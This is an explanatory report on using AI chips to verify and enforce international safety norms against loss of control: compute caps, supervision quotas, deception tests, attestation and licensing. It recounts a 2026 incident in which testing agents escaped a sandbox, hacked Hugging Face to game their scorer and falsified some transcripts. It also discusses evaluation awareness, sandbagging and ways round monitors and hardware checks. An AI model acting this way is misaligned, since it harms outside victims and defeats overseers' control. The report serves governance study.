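# Preventing loss of control of AI through international safety norms enforced in hardware

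## Loss of control and the case for looking at chips

Advanced AI systems run on specialised computer chips, and some researchers have proposed using those chips to hold states to common safety norms. States would agree on how companies and governments may develop and use powerful AI, and the chips would either provide proof that their owners were complying or block work that broke the agreement. The main danger these researchers want to prevent is loss of control, where AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people cannot reliably stop or correct them. No such treaty exists and nobody has built the full system, so the case for it rests mostly on design arguments and calculations, supported by a few observed events.

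### What counts as loss of control

An AI system misbehaves when it does something its developer did not want. The developer has lost control only if it also cannot reliably stop or correct the system.

Misuse by people is a different problem from loss of control. If a criminal tells a model to break into a hospital's network and the model complies, the system has done what its user intended, and the remedies are policing, rules on access and safeguards against such requests. An ordinary malfunction is also different, because the operator can still intervene. If a chatbot invents a court ruling, its operator can withdraw the chatbot the same afternoon. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on warning signs draws the line in much the same place, where people's ability to intervene starts to break down.

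Loss of control has no sharp boundaries. According to Computer Weekly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as one kind of malfunction. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that once society has given AI systems enough access and authority, a simple fault could set off a disaster, even if the system has no aim contrary to ours.

Official definitions also differ on whether a loss of control must be permanent. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The international report, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". A system that eluded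 its operators for a week and then stopped would meet the European definition but probably not the international report's. Stix and colleagues address this by grading events: a deviation is fairly easy to contain, a bounded loss of control does great damage but people can still contain it, and a strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The wider definition is more useful for international norms, since states would want the norms to work long before a failure became permanent.

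### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that plan and act through software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to do it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and it ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to contain its actions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited flaws in an internal service for installing software, reached the internet through it and used it to leave one another messages. The evaluation group METR sent investigators to OpenAI, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

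As far as anyone has reconstructed, the agents were trying to get a passing score. Many of them had tasks with no solution. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to attempts to look up answers. Some agents declined to take part, while others recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. METR also found small falsifications by the agents in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

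The agents plainly acted against their developer's intentions, but it is less clear that OpenAI was unable to stop them. Its staff had the means to intervene but did not understand what they were seeing. OpenAI began halting the test runs on 19 July, the day its security monitoring raised an alert, and later quarantined the weights of the model chiefly responsible. By then the break-in was about a week old, and Hugging Face had already disclosed it without OpenAI realizing that its own agents were behind it. OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to intervene. According to its August technical report, on 27 June its responders traced unusual network activity to the same kind of test, saw that agents were using the service as a message board, and advised that the run need not stop.

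That is a serious failure of oversight, but it is far from a system that nobody can ever switch off. It also happened in a setting where OpenAI had left out protections that it applies to its public products. OpenAI says that restoring the public version's instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but checking OpenAI's claims was outside METR's remit. METR has since called for deeper inquiries, including into whether agents would have gone further under different conditions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible.

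Lawmakers had addressed loss of control before July. Stix and colleagues point to California's Senate Bill 53, which counts it among the incidents that developers must report, and to the European code, which requires them to assess and reduce the risk. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous AI incidents, but it was still not operating in mid-November, according to *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) by VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster. The White House also released a voluntary accord with leading AI companies, asking them, among other things, to make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

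### Why one state's caution may not be enough

If a government orders its developers to slow down, test for longer and watch their models more closely, its own industry bears the cost. In response to the July incident, for example, OpenAI paused part of its training, at what it described as significant cost and delay to its research. In the same post, it predicted that other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon reach comparable capabilities. A pause by one developer makes only its own models safer.

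The pressure is greater between rival states. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) observe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that major states are reluctant to regulate AI heavily without credible assurance that their competitors will do the same. Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that every party would in principle want to supervise its systems properly, yet each could gain ground by interrupting them less often and spending less computing power on monitoring them. Trager (2026) writes in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay on slowing the AI race, that the United States and China each seem to believe they must outpace the other. He sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of development and would start with an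 international standards body instead.

A state that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages of doing so but gets only part of the protection, because it is still exposed to everyone else's accidents. According to VOA, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Trager lists the Chinese company Tencent, as well as Anthropic, Google and Meta, among the developers whose agents have hacked into computer systems.

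Self-interest might slow every country down without an agreement if loss of control would hurt the careless country first and leaders thought the danger both likely and near. The research leaves them room to doubt that it is. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and the ability of a system to copy itself. They judged the evidence "weakly plausible" overall, which is a grade for its quality and direction, not an estimate of probability. None of the studies showed convincingly that its results would carry over from the laboratory to real use, and the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025. The July incident, which had real victims outside the test, partly fills that gap. Even so, one government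 could reasonably press on after reading the evidence, while another slowed down alone.

People can support work on verifiable agreements without first deciding whether AI research should slow down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing it would do more good than harm, and they want the United States to extend its lead over China. They still recommend faster work on technology that would let parties who distrust each other verify an agreement, so that governments have the option if they come to want it.

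At present such parties have few good ways to check whether their rivals are training AI carefully, and a promise to do so is worth little if it cannot be confirmed. Ordinary inspection could mean opening data centres and research records to a competitor, which Petrie and colleagues warn could compromise national security and speed up the race by handing technology to the other side. They argue that an impartial inspector who reported only whether the promise was kept would solve this problem, but that it is extremely hard to find one every major power would trust. They therefore propose building the inspection into the hardware.

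### Why proposals turn to chips

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, software sets the weights by feeding the model a piece of data, measuring how far the output is from the target, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Running the finished model, such as to answer a question, is called inference. Training and inference both require vast amounts of simple arithmetic. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP.

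AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar designs, perform many such operations at once. Developers install thousands of them in data centres, buildings that provide the power, cooling and fast connections the chips need. The resulting processing capacity is called compute.

Model weights are a poor point of control because they are only data. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone who obtains a copy can make more, and the software that trains models is just as easy to copy.

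Chips are physical goods that somebody has to manufacture, ship, install and power, and the largest training runs need a great many of them. A leading GPU of 2023 sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice. At that rate, one chip would need about 8,000 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Completing it in just under four months would take 25,000 chips, and an installation of that size is hard to hide.

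The chips also come through a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs the largest share of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines that print their finest features. If a few such firms adopted a safeguard, it would reach much of the world's new compute. VOA reported that in November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which promised joint action against theft and smuggling. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings. The concentrated supply chain makes chips a practical place to apply common rules, but the United States and its partners hold most of the chokepoints, which gives China reason to be wary.

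The system would not need to include every chip. Aarne and Petrie expect small amounts of compute to go unregistered, and they think this is tolerable because the most powerful models, which take the most compute to build, are likely to pose most of the international risk. The argument is stronger for training than for inference, because a stolen copy of a finished model can run on far fewer chips than were needed to train it.

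Loss of control also differs from misuse in what a chip could detect. Aarne and Petrie doubt that any chip could recognise malicious use, because whether a use is malicious usually depends on what a person does with the result. A model that searches a program for weaknesses performs the same computation for a defender as for an attacker. Norms against loss of control can cover things that leave traces in the computation, such as the size of a training run, whether the developer tested the model during training, or how much compute went into supervising it. Researchers have yet to make many of these norms precise enough for a machine to apply, which is a large part of what makes the proposal difficult.

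A foreign government would also need a way to check that a chip's records are true, and the proposals borrow one from existing computer security. Every chip of this kind runs firmware, the built-in software that controls its basic operation. A chip can also hold a secret number, its private key, and combine it with a message to produce a cryptographic signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that chip and that nobody has altered the message since. An attestation is a statement that a chip signs in this way about its identity, its software or what it has computed. For example, a chip could attest that a certain model took less than an agreed number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. The signature shows where the statement came from, but it doesn't prove that the statement is true. Anyone who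 steals the key or rewrites the firmware can sign false statements that look valid, which is why the proposals emphasize physical protection against tampering.

Petrie and colleagues call their version a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. States would agree on safety norms for advanced AI, and specialists would turn those norms into rules precise enough for a device to apply. Manufacturers would seal each AI chip, or a small group of chips, in a tamper-detecting enclosure with a second processor that monitors what the chip does. That processor would sign statements showing other states that the owner had kept to the norms, without revealing the owner's secrets. States could also set it to block any computation that broke the rules. They could change the rules through regular firmware updates as the technology changed. The proposal raises the questions of whether hardware can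 apply such norms and whether states could accept hardware that does.

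## Safety norms a chip could check

### From a norm to a rule

A safety norm is a shared expectation about how people develop or use advanced AI. Governments could quickly agree on a norm such as "Supervise your AI agents properly" because each would decide for itself what "properly" means. A chip cannot interpret "properly", so it can only enforce a rule, which is a norm made precise enough to apply automatically, such as "at least 10% of the compute used to run this model must go to supervising it".

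To turn a safety norm into a rule a chip can check, drafters need a condition that is clearly either met or not met, and the chip needs access to evidence of which is the case. A chip can count the arithmetic operations it performs, but it cannot detect whether a company's safety team had the authority to delay a launch. The condition also has to be hard to meet without serving the norm's purpose. If a government judges schools only by exam results, schools can raise their results by coaching pupils for the exam and neglecting everything else. A developer could similarly meet the condition in a safety rule while neglecting the safety it was meant to protect.

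Aarne and Petrie consider only candidate norms for preventing loss of control of powerful general-purpose models. They leave out bias and misinformation because states disagree about what those terms cover. They see more agreement that loss of control is worth avoiding, but they concede that even this kind of safety is nebulous and would need further research to define precisely. Their candidates are suggestions for what a future rule might contain, and no state yet relies on chips to check another's compliance with any of them.

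### A cap on training compute

A limit on the size of training runs is the easiest norm to turn into a rule. In the flexHEG design, a second processor beside each AI chip, called the guarantee processor, would count the operations the chip performed in training a model. The system would then add the counts from every chip in the run and compare the total with the limit.

Developers already estimate the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. A common approximation is six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lawmakers use these totals too. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's Senate Bill 53 covers models above 10²⁶.

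Outsiders often have to guess how much compute was used to train a model, because developers publish so little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) charts the training compute of notable models, but has confident estimates for only some of them. An attested count of training compute would improve on these estimates.

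A developer facing a cap on training compute would look for computation that the rule didn't count. If the cap were 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, the developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, stop, and begin a "new" run from the finished weights. After three such runs, the model would have been trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although each run stayed under the cap. Drafters can close this gap by counting all the compute used to produce the starting weights toward the new run's total.

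Reinforcement learning is harder to cap. The model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour whatever led to high scores. The attempts are inference, and they can take up much of the compute. A cap that covers only the adjustments would leave the attempts unlimited, while one that covers all inference would also restrict the ordinary use of finished models. Aarne and Petrie list the amount of reinforcement learning among the facts a device might attest, so a rule could perhaps set a separate limit for it. Drafters would also have to decide whether a large model's compute should count toward the total for a small model trained on its outputs.

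Even a perfect count would be only a rough guide to danger. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, so a fixed cap weakens over time. A cap also applies regardless of how careful a developer is, so it can forbid a careful developer's model that uses only slightly more compute than a careless developer's permitted one.

### A minimum share of compute for supervision

Companies that run AI agents can use other AI systems to read what the agents write and do, and to alert a person or stop an agent if something looks wrong. To keep competing companies from cutting back on this supervision, Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring every operator to use a certain amount of compute to supervise each model it deploys, by whatever method it chooses.

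Suppose states agree on 10% of deployment compute. A company runs a model with 200 billion weights. Running a model takes roughly two FLOP per weight for each token it reads or writes, so this one uses about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 4 × 10²³ FLOP a day if it handles a trillion tokens a day. The company also uses a smaller model, with 20 billion weights, to read all those tokens, which takes another 4 × 10²² FLOP a day.

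Whether the company complies depends on how the rule is worded. Its supervisor uses 10% as much compute as the main model, but 9.1% of their combined compute. If the rule refers to combined compute, the company is about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP a day short.

Once drafters had settled the wording, the guarantee processors could confirm that one model did the main work, that another supervised it, and how many FLOP each used. They would identify each model by a fingerprint, a short number calculated from its weights that changes if anyone alters them. With more effort, they could also check that the supervisor's input text came from the main model, which would catch a company that ran its supervisor on meaningless data to fill the quota.

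These attestations would not show whether the supervision was any good. A supervisor that flagged nothing would use as many FLOP as one of the same size that caught nine out of ten dangerous actions, so the two companies' attestations would look the same. The FLOP count also would not show whether anyone responded to the alarms.

The company would also have to choose between a small supervisor that reads every token and a larger one that reads only some. The small supervisor may miss a subtle deception by a model ten times its size. If the company used a copy of the main model instead, 10% of the total would cover only one token in nine.

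Supervision could also take well under 10% of the chips' time. Chips read existing text much faster than they write new text, because they write one token at a time, which leaves much of their arithmetic capacity idle. If reading were four times as fast, and the main model's work were nearly all writing, supervision that made up 10% of the FLOP would take less than 3% of the chips' time. In that case, supervision's share would be smaller under a rule that counted chip-hours than under one that counted FLOP.

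The rule still makes economic sense, because a company has less reason to supervise badly if it must spend the compute either way. However, the rule doesn't reduce the temptation to interrupt AI systems less often. An operator could set the alarm so that it almost never went off, and its agents would keep working.

Drafters could require a direct test of the supervisor, in which recorded cases of misbehaviour are mixed into the material it reviews and it must flag, say, 95% of them. That would be a better rule, but someone would have to assemble a good collection of cases and keep it secret from the company. Tests of the main model have the same problem.

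### Tests for deception and dangerous capabilities

An evaluation is a set of tasks or conversations used to test how a model behaves or what it can do. A rule could require every new model to pass an evaluation for deception and manipulation. The device would run the test on a model with a known fingerprint, score the answers, and attest that the score was above the pass mark. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a developer with few flexHEG chips could reserve them for evaluating the finished model, since testing takes far less compute than training.

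Tests of this kind are much less mature than counting FLOP. For a device to apply one alone, without revealing anything about the model, the test must work without human judges and resist cheating. Aarne and Petrie say only that it may be possible to develop fairly general evaluations for deception. They also mention that future research might produce automated "lie detection", which would look inside a model for signs that it believed a statement to be false. Until then, human examiners could question a model without seeing its technical details, but the device would no longer be checking the model by itself.

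The obvious way to cheat is to train the model on the test. Keeping the questions secret would help, but some organisation would have to write and hold them, and rival states would want a say in choosing that organisation.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and the human baseline was 0.92. Developers have since released considerably more capable models. A model could recognise a test without cheating in it, but it would have to recognise tests to behave well only during them. The July incident is more direct evidence, since on METR's reading the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

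It is also unclear whether a rule should test a model alone or together with the software around it. If OpenAI is right that its models behave far better with the instructions and software of its public products, a score from one setup does little to predict how the same weights will behave in another. The fingerprint of the weights would be the same in each setup, so a useful rule would also have to cover the surrounding software, which companies change far more often than they train new models.

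Another approach is to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, whatever its inclinations. Aarne and Petrie's example is autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model copies itself to other computers, finds the resources to keep running and adjusts to obstacles. If a model cannot do this, states can stop worrying about that danger without settling whether the model is honest.

A failed attempt shows only that the model failed under those conditions. If a model fails all 300 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb that the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. If 1,200 agents, the number using the message board in July, then tried once each, about 12 could succeed. That calculation assumes that the real task resembles the test, and better tools or a little extra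 training could raise the success rate further.

The developer also has an incentive to make the model do badly. It could give the model poor tools or train it to fail at the tested tasks. A stricter rule would let the examiners train the model on those tasks before measuring its performance, but that would require more compute and much deeper access to a rival's model.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests whether AI models can carry out the steps of replicating themselves, such as obtaining computing resources and copying weights out of a server. The institute found that the models of the time could do many of these steps but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. A treaty could use such a test to detect warning signs, but the test would have to meet a much higher standard to certify that a model was safe.

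### Required design choices

Researchers may eventually discover a model design that makes deception or unwanted autonomy much less likely, and a rule could then require it. A chip would be fairly well suited to checking compliance, because a model's design determines the pattern of calculations the chip performs. Aarne and Petrie raise this possibility without naming a design, and nobody yet knows which one to require.

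A developer might comply with a rule without achieving its purpose. Suppose states required every model to write out its reasoning in plain language before it acted. A device could confirm that the text existed, and perhaps that it came before the action, but could not easily confirm that it described the calculations that led to the action.

Aarne and Petrie also mention the broader idea of avoiding building independent agents and developing AI purely for epistemic functions, such as answering questions and assessing evidence. This distinction would be hard for a chip to check, because the same weights can answer a question or run an agent, depending on whether other software carries out the model's instructions and feeds the results back to it.

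### How the rules would have fared in July 2026

The Hugging Face incident is a demanding test for these candidate norms, because the developer lost track of its agents during an evaluation meant to measure a danger. A supervision rule that covered only deployed models would not have applied. Drafters could extend the rule to internal testing, but a compute quota would still not have corrected the judgement of OpenAI's responders in June, who knew about the message board and let the run continue.

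A rule mandating evaluations would have required roughly what OpenAI was doing. A rule against hacking ability in models might have kept the models out of use, but defenders want that ability too, and someone has to test for it before anyone can apply the rule.

The test lacked a working sandbox, which an AI chip cannot easily check. The chips computed the agents' text, but the commands in that text ran on virtual computers, which usually run on ordinary processors. The agents escaped through an internal service for installing software. States could require developers to run such tests in data centres with no outside connection. Aarne and Petrie imagine such isolation for government and military projects, with only brief statements of compliance leaving the site. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the rest of the building was disconnected, because attestations from the AI chips would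 not cover it.

A cap on training compute could have prevented the incident only if states had set it low enough to stop OpenAI from training the models.

### The strictest detailed proposal

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, drafted an agreement with a cap of that kind. The agreement is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely. That could take decades. In the draft, Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that would eventually include nearly every other state.

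The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and the coalition would monitor them. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring. The upper limit is far below the current frontier and below the compute used to train some openly available models of 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

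Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They chose low thresholds because they think setting them too high would be far worse than setting them too low. They would let the parties adjust the thresholds later.

The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total capacity, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia GPU, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the working speed used earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, 16 H100s would reach the lower threshold, above which a run needs approval, in about 18 days. They would take about five years to reach the upper threshold, above which runs are forbidden. The owner of the largest permitted private cluster could therefore carry out a run that needed approval without anyone noticing, but a forbidden run would take years. This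 is presumably why the draft limits clusters as well as training.

Chips would do only part of the checking. At the start, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored facilities and would first establish whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which should allow more kinds of safe use with fewer inspections. The draft also restricts some AI research, because better algorithms could produce dangerous models under any fixed cap. Chips could not check compliance with those restrictions, so Scher and colleagues would rely on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers.

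The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is strict partly because it avoids the hardest measurements, such as testing for deception or proving that a developer supervised its agents well. They believe that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make advanced AI pursue human values, so they would stop large training runs instead of trying to certify the safe ones. A government that thought the danger was smaller would be giving up a great deal to avoid those measurements. The drawbacks they list are lost benefits from AI, costs to industry, the end of the American lead, possible leaks of sensitive information and some risk of authoritarian abuse. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

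### How far states share these norms

Scientists have gone further than governments. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and that none should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how dangerous it is. These two closely match the tests for replication and deception that Aarne and Petrie proposed a year later, but the scientists could not commit their governments to either.

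American and Chinese officials held a formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the two countries held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations in September 2026. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led that session. At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up the incident channel.

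*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes official US and Chinese statements that describe the purpose of the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Neither quoted passage commits anyone to a limit or a test. The two governments also use different names for the subject. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the presidents agreed to call AI "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement refers to an "AI Dialogue".

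The governments came somewhat closer to a specific norm in November. On the 10th, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th, Bessent said they had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

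That is a norm, but it is still far from a rule. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the two governments have not yet decided which operations count as major or how much human involvement would be enough, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. VOA also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, so an early treaty with binding limits looks unlikely.

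According to the September statements, another session of the dialogue was planned for November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the date as November 27. Whether the session took place, and what it produced, remains unconfirmed.

Testing before release may be the most promising subject for a first shared norm, since Bessent has already put it on the agenda. Abiri (2026), in the commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* for the Chinese outlet Caixin, also proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The countries could start without a treaty. Aarne and Petrie suggest that developers might voluntarily publish attested facts about their training and tests, so that each side could see the other keeping to a norm and feel less pressure to break it.

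Attestation could also help the incident channel. If one government warned the other that a model had tried to cheat its evaluators, the other might suspect a trick to make it slow down. Aarne and Petrie propose that data centres keep verifiable records of their work, so that a government could support such a warning with evidence. A convincing account of the Hugging Face break-in in July would need evidence from the ordinary computers that ran the agents' commands, as well as from the AI chips.

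## How hardware can check or restrict computation

Several mechanisms could give states evidence about what AI chips are doing, or restrict the chips directly. The simplest confirm only where a chip is or which firmware it runs, and build on features chips already have. The most ambitious, the flexHEG, would monitor a whole training run and needs new hardware.

### Location by signal delay

Governments have to find chips before they can monitor them. One way to locate a chip is to time its replies. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. The server checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

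Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. A cautious verifier would still allow for a distance of up to 1,500 km, because the owner could be using a dedicated microwave link, and microwaves travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond.

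A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds could be anywhere within about 1,000 km. That area includes both Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta, so a single reply would not show which country the chip was in. A shorter delay shrinks the circle, and using more servers narrows the area further because the chip must be where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. They think a version that needs only new software could be feasible soon, and Nvidia has already built a tracking tool.

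A quick reply can show that a chip is near a server, but a late one can't prove that the chip is far away or has left the country, because the owner can always delay the reply. The method also locates whichever device holds the private key, so if someone extracted the key and put it in a small computer near the server, that computer could reply while the chip worked elsewhere. Even a genuine reply doesn't show what the chip is computing or who is using it over the internet.

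### Attestation of identity and firmware

Nvidia's H100 can already attest to its identity and firmware. The manufacturer fuses secret keys into each chip. When the chip starts, a process called secure boot blocks any firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed. Many devices also reject older versions, so that an owner can't reinstall firmware with a known flaw. The H100 then signs a report on its identity and firmware, which another computer compares with the expected values. Nvidia sells these features so that customers can process confidential data on machines they don't own.

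Software companies are trying to extend this kind of check from firmware to whole training runs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work by Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. EQTY Lab's system uses keys held in the processors to sign both a record of the first software loaded and a new session key, which then signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can then confirm that the software ran as the developer claims.

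Such a record is hard to fake, but it covers only the work the developer chose to record. The developer can run different software on the same chips the next day. In April 2025, Nvidia's system also worked on only one machine at a time, while frontier training runs use thousands of chips. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would go further. Nvidia did not claim that the system could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

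### Operating licences

A chip with an operating licence has an allowance of time or work that runs down as it operates. Before the allowance runs out, the chip generates a random number and its owner sends the number to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence containing that number, and the chip checks the signature and restores its allowance. The owner can't use the licence twice or give it to another chip, because the numbers would not match. The owner can carry the number and the licence on a memory stick, so the chip needs no internet connection.

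If no valid licence arrives, the chip stops or slows down. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, a training run that normally takes four months would take more than 30 years. Intel already sells a product that unlocks processor features in a similar way, though for commercial reasons.

With three-month licences, an owner could keep using its chips for up to three months after the authority decided to withhold the next licence. Weekly licences would shorten that delay but give operators more work. Petrie and Aarne suggest that isolated data centres could receive frequent licences through a data diode, a device that lets data in but not out. A chip also needs a reliable way to measure its allowance. If it counted only its own working cycles, an owner could leave chips idle and save up months of permitted use.

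A licence check in a single piece of firmware gives an attacker one obvious target. James Petrie has therefore designed a chip with thousands of small security blocks, each of which checks licences independently and controls a piece of essential circuitry. Each block uses about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks this is barely enough transistors once designers add protection against known attacks.

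A licence doesn't show how the owner used the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing it only after auditors have seen evidence that the owner kept to the rules, so the authority would still need attestation or inspections to get that evidence.

### Limits on networking

In a conventional training run, thousands of chips exchange results every few seconds. A rule could let each chip communicate quickly with a fixed group of approved chips, known as a pod, but only slowly with any others. Each chip would check the other device's identity before allowing a fast connection. Developers could still use a pod to run finished models or train small ones, but would struggle to combine many pods for a large training run.

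Ansari discusses a proposal, which began with a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, to limit communication outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. An H100 can exchange data with its neighbours at up to 900 gigabytes per second and with the wider network at up to 128. At two bytes per weight, the updates to a model with 100 billion weights total 200 gigabytes. Sending them would take less than two seconds at 128 gigabytes per second, but over three minutes at 1 gigabyte per second. Developers split the updates among many chips, which shortens both times, but the restricted connection would still be 128 times slower.

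A developer could respond to a bandwidth limit by exchanging updates less often. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, and one run, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its computers only once every 38 minutes. In that time, even a 1-gigabyte-per-second connection could carry 2.3 terabytes, enough for all the weights of a trillion-weight model. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier training. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would stop frontier training while still allowing legitimate scientific computing, and no chip yet enforces such a limit.

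### Metering of compute

The H100 already has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, network traffic and power. To turn these into a meter, designers would have to stop owners from resetting them. The chip would sign its readings at regular intervals, and a verifier would add up the readings from every chip. Designers could also combine the meter with a licence, so that the chip stopped after an agreed number of FLOP.

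The existing counters are a weak basis for a treaty because engineers built them for debugging and owners can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers them better suited to domestic regulation, where companies are likely to cooperate.

Even a perfect meter would show only how much a chip had computed, not which model the computation was for. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 20% of a data centre for training and the rest for inference, when the whole data centre is training one model. If the data centre had performed 10²⁶ FLOP, the chips' readings would all be correct, but the developer would declare only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as training.

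Patterns of power use, memory traffic and networking could help to expose an operator's false claims about its computation. Ansari cites a classifier that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against operators who disguised their work.

### The flexHEG

To count the compute used for a particular model, a device has to identify which computations contributed to that model. The flexHEG would do this with its guarantee processor, which would sit on the path that data takes into and out of the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne call a component in this position an interlock. An interlock would read the data directly, whereas a processor plugged into a spare slot would depend on other components for its readings, which an attacker could falsify. The interlock would also encrypt whatever left the enclosure. The interlock's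 designers could treat the AI chip as a black box, so the manufacturer would need to reveal less of the chip's design.

The guarantee processor can be far slower than the AI chip. Ideally it would have about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell GPU, which has 192 largely identical computing units. It could recompute small, random samples of the chip's results. If it checked one block of results in 200, it would miss a single false block 99.5% of the time, but it would miss all of 1,000 false blocks less than 1% of the time. This works only if the developer can't predict which blocks the processor will check and can't show it false data.

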